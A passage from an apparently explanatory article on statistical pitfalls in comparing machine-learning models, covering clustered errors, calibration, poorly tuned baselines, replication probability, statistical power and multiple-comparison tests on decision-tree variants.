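| MGSM, maths problems in ten languages (Miller) | 10 | 1.88 | 0.08 |
| RACE-H, questions on passages (Miller) | about 3 | 1.10 | 0.003 |
| Simulation, weakest correlation (Mandujano Reyes) | 8–16 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Simulation, stronger correlation (Mandujano Reyes) | 8–16 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
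| Simulation, strongest correlation (Mandujano Reyes) | 8–24 | 2.1 | 0.12 |

DROP's 9,622 questions estimate a model's score only as precisely as about 1,000 independent questions would. These ratios are for a single model's score. To compare two models, the researcher applies the three steps to the differences between them, and the ratio is often smaller because pairing removes some of the shared difficulty. Chandrahas links the threefold figure to sampling several answers to the same question, but Miller measured it on questions that share a passage. Repeated answers to one question also form a group and need the same correction.

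Averaging within clips gives almost exactly the clustered standard error when the groups are about the same size, as they are here, although Williams calls it a conservative solution. If the seconds within a clip were unrelated, their averages would vary less, and the t-test would account for this. Averaging does raise Cohen's d, as it did for the cross-validation folds.

If anything, 176 is too high, because the three mice in a clip share the same clutter and lighting and hide one another. In the worst case only the 60 clips are independent, which would lower t to about 4.1 and raise p to about 0.0001. The clips for training, validation and testing also come from only 15 cages, with no cage in more than one of the three sets, so there are far fewer than 60 independent observations for judging how the classifiers would do on new cages. This lack of independence does not explain the SVM's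 deficit, which has a different cause.

### Outputs that were not probabilities

An SVM's raw output measures how far a case lies from the boundary between the two classes. It can rank cases from most to least likely to be visible, but it is not a probability. Williams's SVM produced numbers between 0 and 1, which the first analysis treated as probabilities, but they were probably not calibrated. When a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be visible.

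In Williams's averages, logistic regression scored −0.07 when the mouse was visible and −2.69 when it was hidden. A program that ignored the video and always gave a 93% probability that the mouse was visible would score −0.07 and −2.66. Its overall average would be about −0.25, the same as logistic regression's, so it would also have beaten the SVM by about a third of a point. The SVM's average must have been about −0.6, equivalent to a probability of 0.55 for the correct answer.

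Unlike logistic regression, such a program would be useless for finding hidden mice. On the validation data of Camilleri and colleagues, logistic regression caught about half of the seconds when a mouse was hidden, while wrongly discarding 8% of those when it was visible. The average log probability barely reflects this ability, because most of the score depends on whether a classifier's confidence matches how often mice are visible.

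Platt scaling, named after John Platt, who proposed it for SVMs, converts a classifier's output into a better probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × output + b)))

The researcher chooses a and b on labelled data so that the probabilities fit the true answers as well as possible. When a is positive, recalibration changes the probabilities but not the order of the cases. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.6 to each of a set of seconds, and the mouse is visible in 93% of them. Its average score on these seconds is −0.54. Changing each 0.6 to 0.93 raises the score by 0.29, to −0.25, although the classifier is no better at telling visible mice from hidden ones.

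*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains that the loss on a log-probability score is the sum of a calibration error, which the best possible rescaling would remove, and a refinement error, which remains because the classifier cannot fully separate the classes. The paper lists SVMs among the models that typically need rescaling.

Williams applied Platt scaling to all four classifiers and again compared logistic regression with the other three. The Bayesian rule did not establish in any of the three comparisons whether the classifiers were practically different or practically equivalent.

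Williams gives no new p-values, but the rule puts a lower limit on them. With 176 observations and the default region of a tenth of a standard deviation either way, one classifier counts as better only when t is above about 3. No classifier counted as better after recalibration, so each new p-value must have been above roughly 0.003. That is at least tens of millions of times larger than 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹, but some of the differences could still have been significant at the 0.05 level.

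The analysis could not have found the classifiers "practically equivalent" with so few observations. Even if the average difference had been exactly zero, only about 82% of the posterior probability would have fallen inside the region of practical equivalence, and the rule requires 95%. Reaching 95% would have taken almost 400 observations. The rescaled results are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers are equally good.

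The original p-value was correct for the numbers Williams tested. Logistic regression's raw outputs were better probabilities than the SVM's, which matters to anyone who plans to use them unchanged. But Camilleri and colleagues only needed a cut-off below which a mouse counts as hidden, and the order of the outputs is enough to set one. They compared the classifiers with ROC curves, which show the trade-off between the two kinds of error at every cut-off and do not depend on calibration. Logistic regression was best at most cut-offs and naive Bayes at some. The SVM was not one of the two leading candidates, so it may well be somewhat worse at this task, but the p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ is poor evidence for that.

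The choice of metric can reverse the winner. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the probability that each of 6,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true, was true. Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time, clearly better than chance. But its Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities (lower is better), was 0.277, worse than the 0.25 obtained by always answering 50%. A rough calculation from the published interval gives p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰ in favour of the constant answer, even though that answer contains no information about any hypothesis. Platt scaling corrected much of the miscalibration without changing the ranking, but it needs labelled examples, which a user may not have.

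### Models that did not get equal treatment

The p-value from a significance test depends on the metric used to score the models, on which scores the researcher treats as independent, and on how well the researcher prepared each model. A reader cannot check the last of these from the scores. Drummond, for example, complains about researchers who tune only their own method. A larger test set will make the p-value in such a comparison smaller without making the comparison fairer.

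In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in research on LoRA, which adapts a language model to a new task with little computation by training a small set of added parameters. Many papers propose improved versions. One of them, PiSSA, changes the starting values of the added parameters, and its developers reported a gain of around 10% on a maths benchmark. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 such papers and found that 46 used a single fixed learning rate, the setting that controls how far the parameters move at each training step. Different methods work best at different rates, so a shared rate can favour one of them.

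They then trained both methods on maths problems at twelve learning rates, three times each. The table gives some of the results for a model with about a billion parameters and a batch size (the number of examples per training step) of 16. The p-values are new, calculated with an ordinary t-test from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead, in points | p-value |
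|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 for both | 11.2% | 16.1% | 4.9 | 0.00003 |
| 0.00036 for both | 19.9% | 16.1% | −3.8 | 0.002 |
| Best rate for each | 20.0% | 20.6% | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The first two rows are both clearly significant but support opposite conclusions. Most of the difference disappears when each method uses its best rate. At the larger batch size of 64, PiSSA's lead after tuning was only 0.2 points (p about 0.75). Across the ten methods and several models that Lee and colleagues tested, the best results were within about 1 to 2 points of each other. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and note that some versions they left out had gained about 2% even after thorough tuning.

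Poorly tuned baselines have also inflated claims about optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that tuning the learning rate alone could make the standard optimizer, AdamW, up to twice as fast on a widely used training recipe. Several new optimizers had been reported to be twice as fast as AdamW. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the figure fell to about 1.1.

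Unequal treatment can also be an accident. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) re-examined a method for adapting a pretrained model to detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings. Its developers had reported a gain of 36.2 points in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. In the released code, the default settings gave the baseline its pretrained weights but started the adapted model from random ones. When both started from the pretrained weights, the difference was −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 2.6. No setting that Johny and Sankoorikal tried reproduced the whole published table, so the default may not fully explain the reported gain.

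Features from a randomly initialised model beat pretrained ones by about 36 points on a test set of 16,964 windows of recording, but those windows came from only two patients. The advantage disappeared when Johny and Sankoorikal repeated the comparison on five different groups of patients. They also gave the baseline and the adapted model the same search over 30 training configurations, and two gains of about 21 points that had been measured with fixed settings shrank. Across 18 comparisons, the average effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points.

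## How often a significant result would be significant again

Johny and Sankoorikal repeated the comparison on other groups of patients and found that a 36-point lead was unreliable. Most researchers run a comparison once and treat a small p-value as a sign that a repeat would give the same result. *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) investigates how reliable that sign is. In its opening example, classifier A beats classifier B across 44 data sets with p = 0.01, and the reader has to guess the chance that an exact repeat would give another significant win for A.

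Berrar puts the chance that the result would be significant again at about 75%. For a p-value just under 0.05, the chance is close to 50%. Many people would say 99%, as 60% of 70 academic psychologists did when the psychologist Michael Oakes asked them a similar question in 1986.

In this section, repeating an experiment means using the same algorithms, sample sizes and test on new data from the same population. A repeat succeeds if its result is significant at the 0.05 level in the same direction as the original. Machine-learning researchers have also used "replicability" in a weaker sense that involves no new data. For example, Bouckaert, in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, estimated how often a result stays the same when a researcher splits the same data differently.

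### The simple calculation

The chance that a repeat is significant is the power of the experiment, which depends on the true difference. Nobody knows the true difference, so the simplest estimate, which Steven Goodman discussed in 1992, assumes that it equals the observed one. For p = 0.01 the calculation goes as follows:

1. A two-sided p-value of 0.01 means that the observed difference is 2.58 standard errors from zero.
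2. If the true difference is also 2.58 standard errors, the results of repeats will follow a normal curve centred on 2.58 with a standard deviation of 1.
3. A repeat is significant if its result is above 1.96.
4. The share of the curve above 1.96 is Φ(2.58 − 1.96) = Φ(0.62) = 0.73, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x.

When p = 0.05, the observed difference is exactly at the significance threshold, so half of repeat experiments fall short of it. The GNN led the language model on German–English by 2.07 standard errors, which gives a 54% chance of another significant lead on 1,000 new items.

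### Formulas for data sets and for folds

Berrar first compares two classifiers by counting the data sets on which each wins. With 44 data sets, classifier A needs at least 29 wins for p to be below 0.05. If A wins exactly 29, its estimated chance of winning on each data set is 29/44, or 66%. At that rate, a repeat has a 57% chance of giving A 29 or more wins again. A p-value of about 0.01 corresponds to 31 wins, for which the same calculation gives an 80% chance of 29 or more wins in a repeat. A Bayesian version, which pulls the estimated win rate slightly towards one half, gives 76%.

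Counting wins ignores their size, so Berrar prefers a formula based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

chance of a significant repeat = Φ((Z − 1.96)/s)

Z is the test's result measured in standard errors, and s is how much Z varies between repeats. The researcher estimates s by resampling the cases in each data set and retraining the classifiers. When s is 1, the calculation reduces to the simple one.

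For cross-validation, Berrar starts from the corrected t-test and assumes that the true difference, measured in standard errors, equals the observed t. The chance that a repeat would be significant is then calculated from the noncentral t-distribution, which describes how t varies when the true difference isn't zero. With ten folds, t has to exceed 2.26 to be significant, and if the observed t is exactly 2.26, a repeat has a 52% chance of being significant.

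Berrar tested the formulas on synthetic data, which can supply as many fresh samples as needed. Each of the four simulations increased the difference between two classifiers in steps, with 1,000 repeats at each step. One simulation compared two copies of the same support vector machine, one of which was given the correct answers to a few test cases. With 3% of the answers revealed, the average result had p = 0.034, and only about half of the repeats were significant. With 2% revealed, the average result was not significant (p = 0.085), but a fifth of the repeats were.

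The next table gives the setting in each simulation where the share of significant repeats was closest to 95%.

| Comparison | p-value of the average result | Significant repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and SVM, 20 data sets | 0.0027 | 95.7% |
| Naive Bayes and SVM, 44 data sets | 0.0016 | 94.4% |
| Two copies of an SVM, one with some answers, ten folds | 0.0043 | 96.6% |
| SVM and random forest, ten folds | 0.0025 | 95.9% |

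The four p-values average 0.0028, and Berrar recommends that researchers who claim a new discovery aim for about 0.003.

### Where the 95% comes from

When a comparison gives p = 0.003, the simple calculation gives only an 84% chance that a repeat will have a p-value below 0.05. That chance reaches 95% when the original p-value is about 0.0003. The chance that a repeat of the p = 0.003 comparison will also have a p-value below 0.003 is about a half.

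In cross-validation, the difference comes from the number of folds. A t-test on ten folds estimates the spread from only ten numbers, so large values of t are fairly common even when the classifiers are equal. A p-value of 0.003 therefore requires a t of about 4.0, compared with 2.97 on a test set with thousands of items. The formula uses the observed t as the true difference, so the same p-value corresponds to a larger assumed difference in cross-validation.

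| p-value | Chance of a significant repeat, thousands of items | Chance of a significant repeat, ten folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.01 | 73% | 82% |
| 0.003 | 84% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 99% |

For comparisons over data sets, the reason is that Z has a maximum and varies less close to it. With 20 data sets, the maximum is about 3.9, which Z reaches when A wins on all of them. The published figures imply that s was only about 0.57 in the first row of the simulation table, which raises the estimate from 85% to 97%.

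The threshold of 0.003 therefore suits ten-fold cross-validation and small collections of data sets. A comparison of two models on thousands of items needs a p-value of 0.0003 for the same 95% chance that a repeat would be significant.

The p-values in the simulations are also calculated from the average of 1,000 runs, so they reflect the true difference between the classifiers. A researcher has only one run, which may be a lucky one. In one of Berrar's settings, naive Bayes won on about 15 of 20 data sets on average, and 54% of the runs gave a significant number of wins. But in 90 of the 1,000 runs it won on 18 data sets, which gives p = 0.0004. For such a run, the win-counting formula would give a 99% chance that a repeat would be significant.

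### Why significant results overstate the difference

Lucky runs like this are more likely to be significant, so the observed difference in a significant result is usually too large. In the first section's example, where model A is truly 1 point better than B, only 17% of tests on 1,000 items are significant. When A's lead is significant, it averages 2.5 points. A researcher who sees a 2.5-point lead (p = 0.013) would estimate a 70% chance that a second test will be significant, but the true chance is 17%.

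The next table extends this calculation to other test sets. The true lead is 1 point in every row.

| Test items | Chance of a significant result | Average lead when A wins significantly, in points | Significant results that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

Statisticians call an exaggerated significant result a type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a type S (sign) error. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites an extreme case from Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. In a study with 6% power, significant results were 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% had the wrong sign.

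A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse when the test set is small. With 1,000 items and a threshold of 0.003, only 2.5% of experiments are significant, and A's average lead in those experiments is 3.3 points. Choosing the best of several candidates inflates scores similarly, even without a significance test.

### How much power language-processing experiments have

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examines statistical power in language-processing research. For GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it estimates how much a new model would have to improve on the best existing one for a test to have 80% power, and compares this with the average gain in papers that claimed a new best result.

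| Task | Test items | Gain needed for 80% power, in points | Average claimed gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical gain is well below what the test can reliably detect. If the true gain on MRPC were 0.63 points, a test would have about 19% power, and the significant gains would average about 1.4 points. Card and colleagues suggested considering whether to stop using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

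Because most of the papers had not published a significance test on the test set, Card and colleagues predicted the power of each comparison from the other published results. They estimated that 46% of them had at least 80% power. This estimate is rough because it depends on a regression that explained about two thirds of the variation in the size of the gains.

Experiments with human judges looked worse. In 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% of these experiments used 100 items or fewer, and the most common design had three people rate each item. With 100 items and typical variation between raters, this design has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about a fifth of the rating scale. Machine translation did better, since a test on 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a gain of one point in BLEU, a score that compares a translation with human ones.

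Today's leading models have long outgrown GLUE, but newer evaluations can have the same problem. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, looked at quantization, which shrinks a language model by storing its parameters with less precision. They give a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will detect with 80% power:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(share of items with disagreement / number of items)

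If the full and compressed models disagree on 10% of items, the smallest gap in their scores that a test can reliably detect is 8.9 points with 100 items and 4.0 points with 500. In a small trial with four older models and 500 items per benchmark, the largest observed gap was 3.2 points, so at a 10% disagreement rate the trial could not show whether compression had harmed the models. But Zhuang and colleagues did not measure the disagreement rate, and at 5% the limit would be 2.8 points, which is smaller than the largest observed gap.

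Safety improvements are hard to detect because the failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a new version of a model that cuts the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Across eight test suites, the power to detect this improvement ranged from 15% to 59%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test.

### How many significant results are false

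Power also affects how many significant results are false, as the first section's example of 1,000 changes to a model showed. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 ideas really improve a model, and that researchers test all 1,000 with 50% power and a threshold of 0.05.

| | Idea works | Idea does nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Not significant | 100 | 760 | 860 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

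Of the 140 significant results, 40 are false, or 29%. In general, if a share w of the ideas work and α is the significance level,

false share = α(1 − w) / (α(1 − w) + power × w)

| Ideas that work | 20% power | 50% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 6% |
| 10% | 69% | 47% | 36% |
| 1% | 96% | 91% | 86% |

Whether a significant result would be significant again often depends more on the share of tested ideas that work than on the test's power. If a team tests ideas that are unlikely to work, most of its significant results at the 0.05 level will be false positives, however large its test set is.

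A threshold of 0.003 removes most false positives. In the first section's example, tests on 10,000 items would pick out about 58 of the 100 useful changes and 3 of the 900 useless ones, so false positives would fall from about a third of the significant results to about 4%. But the tests would miss 42 useful changes instead of 11.

The share of significant results that would fail to repeat can be much larger than the share that are false. In the two-by-two table, 100 of the 140 significant results are real and 40 (29%) are false. Only half of the real ones and about one of the false ones would be significant again, so 64% would fail to repeat. A failed repeat is therefore weak evidence that the original finding was false.

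van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, object to the two-by-two table itself. Effects are rarely exactly zero, they argue, and the power of real studies varies continuously instead of being 5% for false ideas and some fixed, higher number for true ones. They analysed 16 collections of results, about 180,000 studies in all, from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated that a result with p = 0.05 has a 30% to 44% chance of being significant again, but an 81% to 97% chance of having the right direction. Their optimism doesn't extend to studies with questionable research practices.

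The table is still a useful warning if "does nothing" means "makes a difference too small to matter". On a moderately sized test set, ideas with such small effects produce significant results only slightly more often than the 5% in the table.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of repeating?

The psychologist Jeff Miller (not the Miller who measured clustered standard errors) concluded in 2009 that researchers cannot reliably determine the probability of replication, and advised against using it. Berrar's intervals support his conclusion. For 29 wins on 44 data sets, the estimated probability of replication is 57%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 99%. The lower end rises above 50% only at 35 wins (p about 0.0001) or more. Berrar acknowledges the problem and sees no way to solve it with data from only one study.

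The estimate is also a form of power calculated from the observed result, a practice Card and colleagues call a trap. Like the 49% that Neumann and colleagues got for their mammography test, it gives no information beyond the p-value. It can still help readers who would otherwise guess that the chance of a second significant result is 99%, provided they treat it as optimistic.

Peter Killeen proposed in 2005 to average over all possible true differences, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. For p = 0.01, such averaging lowers the simple estimate from 73% to about 67%. But *prep misestimates the probability of replication* (2009) found that Killeen's measure, prep, misjudges the true probability, especially for small effects. This is probably because the weights use only the one result, so large differences are assumed beforehand to be as plausible as small ones.

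A better estimate requires knowing how large true differences usually are. Suppose the true differences in some line of research follow a normal curve around zero and are typically about as large as the standard error, like the 1-point lead on 1,000 items. A result with p = 0.01 then has about a 29% chance of being significant again. If the true differences are typically twice as large, the chance is about 53%.

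In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) applied this approach to real studies. They estimated the distribution of true effects in a field from its published results, then averaged the power over the effects that could have produced a given p-value. In experimental economics, psychology and social science, a result with p = 0.05 had a 10% to 25% chance of being significant again at the same sample size, and one with p = 0.01 had a 23% to 40% chance. For an 80% chance, the p-value had to be about 0.0001 or less. On 70 findings that other teams had tried to replicate, their forecasts were about as accurate as those of prediction markets in which researchers had bet on the outcomes.

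These numbers don't carry over directly to machine learning, where test sets can be much larger and true differences may have a different distribution. Economics studies with larger samples had higher chances, 34% to 50% at p = 0.05. But the method shows that Berrar's 50% chance for p = 0.05 is closer to a best case than to a typical one.

Real repeats also vary in more ways than simulated ones. Berrar notes that other researchers may choose different data sets, and that neural networks give different results from different random starting points. According to *How to Tell When a Result Will Replicate* (2022), standard tests do not account for such variation between experiments and therefore overstate the certainty of results.

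Vu and Faridani recommend repeating the experiment rather than setting a stricter threshold, partly because a stricter threshold would discard useful evidence. They calculated that in experimental economics, a finding with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being a near-zero effect (less than about a third of a standard error). A successful repeat lowers this chance to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%.

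## Four versions of a decision-tree learner: the test shows that some differ but not which

When a test rejects equality between two models, the sign of the gap shows which is ahead, but rejecting equality among three or more doesn't show which of them differ or how they rank. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, worked through a case in which one test rejects equality among four models but the follow-up test doesn't detect a difference between any pair. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, call this two-step procedure the long-standing "gold standard" for comparing several classifiers.

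### Four versions, fourteen data sets

The models are versions of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions about its features. Two settings control how detailed the tree becomes: m, the smallest number of training examples allowed in a leaf (an end point of the tree), and cf, which affects how much of the finished tree the program prunes. The original version keeps both settings fixed. The other three tune m, cf or both by trying up to 36 combinations in cross-validation on the training data.

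Demšar measured each version's AUROC on 14 data sets and ranked the versions on each one, with 1 for the best and shared ranks for ties. Ranks avoid the problems of averaging AUROC over data sets. An AUROC of 0.90 may be poor on an easy data set and excellent on a hard one, so the average has no clear meaning, and one extreme data set can dominate it. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the differences.

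| Version of C4.5 | Average rank | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 3.143 | 0.805 |
| m tuned | 2.000 | 0.820 |
| cf tuned | 2.893 | 0.809 |
| Both tuned | 1.964 | 0.827 |

Tuning both settings raised the average AUROC by 2.2 points, but about a third of that gain came from a single data set, where AUROC rose by 10 points.

### Rejecting "all equal"

Four versions make six pairs, and testing each pair at the 0.05 level would raise the family-wise error rate to about 26%. The usual procedure therefore starts with an omnibus test of a single null hypothesis, that all the models perform equally well. Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which uses only the ranks. Under the null, each version's expected average rank is 2.5. With N data sets and k models, the test works as follows:

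1. Subtract 2.5 from each average rank, square the results and add them: 0.4133 + 0.2500 + 0.1543 + 0.2870 = 1.1046.
2. Multiply by 12N/(k(k + 1)), which is 12 × 14/(4 × 5) = 8.4. The result, 9.28, is the Friedman statistic.
3. Convert it to F = (N − 1) × 9.28/(N(k − 1) − 9.28) = 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69. Iman and Davenport proposed this step in 1980 because the original statistic rejects too rarely.
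4. Compare F with 2.85, the value it would exceed 5% of the time if the null were true.

Since 3.69 is larger than 2.85, the test rejects equality. The p-value is about 0.02.

### No pair stands out

The next step is a post-hoc test to find the pairs that differ. The Nemenyi test compares every pair of models with a single critical difference, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant:

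critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

The square root is the standard error of a gap between two average ranks under the null, here 0.488. The value of q is 2.569, rather than the 1.96 used for one pair chosen in advance, because the largest of the six gaps among four models is more likely to be big by chance than any particular one. The critical difference is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. The largest gap, between the original and the version with both settings tuned, is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly.

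If the four versions are not all equal, at least three of the six pairs must differ. The minimum occurs when three versions are equal and the fourth differs from them. The Friedman test is therefore evidence for at least three differences, but the Nemenyi test cannot identify any of them.

The two tests disagree because the Friedman statistic adds up how far all four ranks lie from 2.5, while the Nemenyi test depends only on the gap between two models at a time. Here all four ranks are some distance from 2.5, two on each side. If the best and worst ranks had been unchanged but the middle two had both been 2.5, F would have been 2.1 and the Friedman test would not have rejected equality either. The tests could also disagree the other way: with the middle two at 2.5 and a gap of 1.30 between the best and the worst, that pair would differ significantly under the Nemenyi test, but F would be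 about 2.6, too small to reject "all equal".

Demšar attributes the failure to find a differing pair to the lower power of the post-hoc test, and says we can conclude only that some of the algorithms differ. In his simulations, this failure occurred only a few times in a thousand. The C4.5 result was also close to significant, since the same average ranks on 16 data sets would have shown a significant difference between the best version and the original.

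At a significance level of 0.10, the critical difference falls to 1.12, and the original is significantly worse than both versions with a tuned m. The version with only cf tuned does not differ significantly from any of the other three. Demšar concludes that the data are insufficient to tell whether it performs like the original or like the versions with a tuned m. He calls it "statistical nonsense" to say that it performs like both, since they differ from each other.

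### Seventy-four orderings left

If models can tie, two models have three possible orderings: A is better, B is better, or they are equal. Rejecting equality leaves two, and the sign of the difference between the models points to one of them. Four models have 75 possible orderings. In 24 there are no ties, in 36 exactly two models tie, in 14 the models fall into two levels, and in one all four are equal. The Friedman test rejects only the ordering in which all four are equal, which leaves 74.

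This is the multiple-alternatives problem. The null hypothesis is one ordering of the models and the alternative is all the others, so evidence against the null doesn't favour any particular ordering. Five models have 541 orderings and six have 4,683, and in each case an omnibus test rules out only one. A smaller p-value doesn't help, because even p = 10⁻²⁰ would leave 74 possible orderings of four models.

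Ties between different models are rare in practice, so before running the test most researchers would have considered only the 24 orderings without ties. The Friedman test doesn't exclude any of them. Each ordering also allows differences of any size, from a thousandth of a point to 30 points.

The average ranks suggest an ordering, with the version that has both settings tuned in first place and the original in last. But the small p-value is evidence only that some versions differ, so a paper that cites it as support for this ordering claims much more than the test shows.

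### Asking a narrower question

Researchers can make fewer comparisons by choosing a more specific question before they see the results. Someone who has written a tuning procedure for C4.5 needs to know only whether each tuned version is better than the original, not how the tuned versions compare with one another. The original then serves as a control, and there are three comparisons instead of six.

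The Bonferroni–Dunn test uses the same standard error as the Nemenyi test but corrects for only three comparisons. With q = 2.394, the critical difference is 1.17 (Demšar prints 1.16). The version with both settings tuned leads the original by 1.179 ranks, so it is significantly better. The version with only m tuned leads by 1.143, just below the critical difference.

Dividing each gap by the standard error of 0.488 gives a z-value, which determines the p-value. Holm's method, which loosens the threshold after each rejection, identifies a second version as significantly better.

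| Version compared with the original | Gap in average rank | z | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 1.179 | 2.42 | 0.016 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 |
| m tuned | 1.143 | 2.34 | 0.019 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 |
| cf tuned | 0.250 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The first two p-values are below their thresholds and the third is not. Bonferroni–Dunn compares all three with 0.017, so it does not find a significant difference for the version with only m tuned. Demšar also tried Hochberg's and Hommel's methods, which gave the same result as Holm's.

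The next table shows how the verdict depends on the question. The last two rows are new calculations that use the same ranks.

| Question fixed in advance | Gap in rank needed | Versions that beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the six pairs differ? (Nemenyi) | 1.25 | none |
| Which tuned versions differ from the original? (Bonferroni–Dunn) | 1.17 | both tuned |
| Which tuned versions differ from the original? (Holm) | 1.17, then 1.09 | both tuned, m tuned |
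| Which tuned versions are better than the original? (one-sided Bonferroni) | 1.04 | both tuned, m tuned |
| Does tuning m make a difference? (one comparison) | 0.96 | m tuned |

As with two models, the error rates hold only for a question chosen beforehand. If all four versions are equally good and a researcher tests only the best-scoring against the worst-scoring, as if that pair had been chosen in advance, a false positive occurs about 20% of the time instead of 5%. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, add that repeating the analysis with a different control each time can also break the guarantee on false positives. They therefore recommend testing all pairs in review papers, which have no natural control.

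### The top two

Each significant difference rules out some of the 75 orderings. If we know only that the version with both settings tuned beats the original, 31 remain. If we also know that the version with only m tuned beats the original, 19 remain. The version with both settings tuned is the sole winner in only five of those 19, the version with only m tuned in another five, and the version with only cf tuned in three. The remaining six have a tie for first place.

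None of the procedures finds a significant difference between the two leading versions. Their average ranks, 1.964 and 2.000, differ by 0.036, and a test of that pair alone gives p = 0.94. The version with both settings tuned has the higher AUROC on six data sets, the lower on five, and the same on three. If the average ranks stayed the same, the Nemenyi test would need more than 17,000 data sets to find a significant difference. The version with both settings tuned still averages 0.7 points more AUROC, and it is unclear whether that is a real advantage, so these results don't show that the two are equal.

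Demšar concludes that tuning m seems to help and that the experiments detected no improvement from tuning cf. This caution is warranted because the 95% interval for the effect of tuning cf runs from a loss of 0.7 ranks to a gain of 1.2. Naming a winner would have required a different kind of analysis, such as a model confidence set, which lists the models that could still be the best.

### Getting more out of all the pairs

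García and Herrera consider the Nemenyi test too conservative and describe methods that find more differences with the same protection against false positives. These methods use the fact that hypotheses about pairs are not logically independent. If C1 differs from C2, then C3 must differ from at least one of them.

For four models, this means that once one pair differs, at most three of the six hypotheses of equality can still be true. Holm's method allows for five true hypotheses and compares the second-smallest p-value with 0.05/5, while Shaffer's method compares it with 0.05/3. A method by Bergmann and Hommel checks every combination of equalities that could hold at once. There are 14 such combinations for four models, 51 for five and 21,146 for nine, so the method soon needs a lot of computation.

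García and Herrera compared five classifiers on 30 data sets. Of the ten pairs, the Nemenyi test found four significant differences, Holm's method five, Shaffer's six, and Bergmann and Hommel's eight. The eight differences sort the classifiers into three groups: C4.5 and naive Bayes at the top, a nearest-neighbour method and a rule learner called CN2 in the middle, and a kernel method at the bottom. That leaves nine of the 541 orderings, which differ only in how the classifiers within the top and middle groups compare. This result is very informative, but it doesn't show whether C4.5 or naive Bayes is better.

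These methods don't help with the four versions of C4.5, because they all begin by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and here it is 0.016. Logical links between the hypotheses help only after the first rejection.

### When other models decide between A and B

Another weakness of average ranks is that adding a third model can change the gap between two models' average ranks, even if their scores stay the same. This happens because a model's rank on each data set depends on all the models compared.

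If A beats B on 12 of 20 data sets, a sign test, which counts only wins, gives p = 0.50, so there is no good evidence that either is better. If we add three other models and apply the Nemenyi test, the critical difference for five models and 20 data sets is 2.728 × 0.5 = 1.36. On data sets where the three others rank between A and B, the winner is four places ahead of the loser. Otherwise it is one place ahead.

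| When the other three rank between A and B | A's lead in average rank | Nemenyi verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only when A wins | (12 × 4 − 8 × 1)/20 = 2.0 | A is significantly better |
| Never | (12 × 1 − 8 × 1)/20 = 0.2 | no significant difference |
| Only when B wins | (12 × 1 − 8 × 4)/20 = −1.0 | B is ahead, not significantly |

A's scores are the same in all three rows, and so are B's. Only the other models in the comparison determine whether A's lead over B is significant, and even which of the two is ahead.

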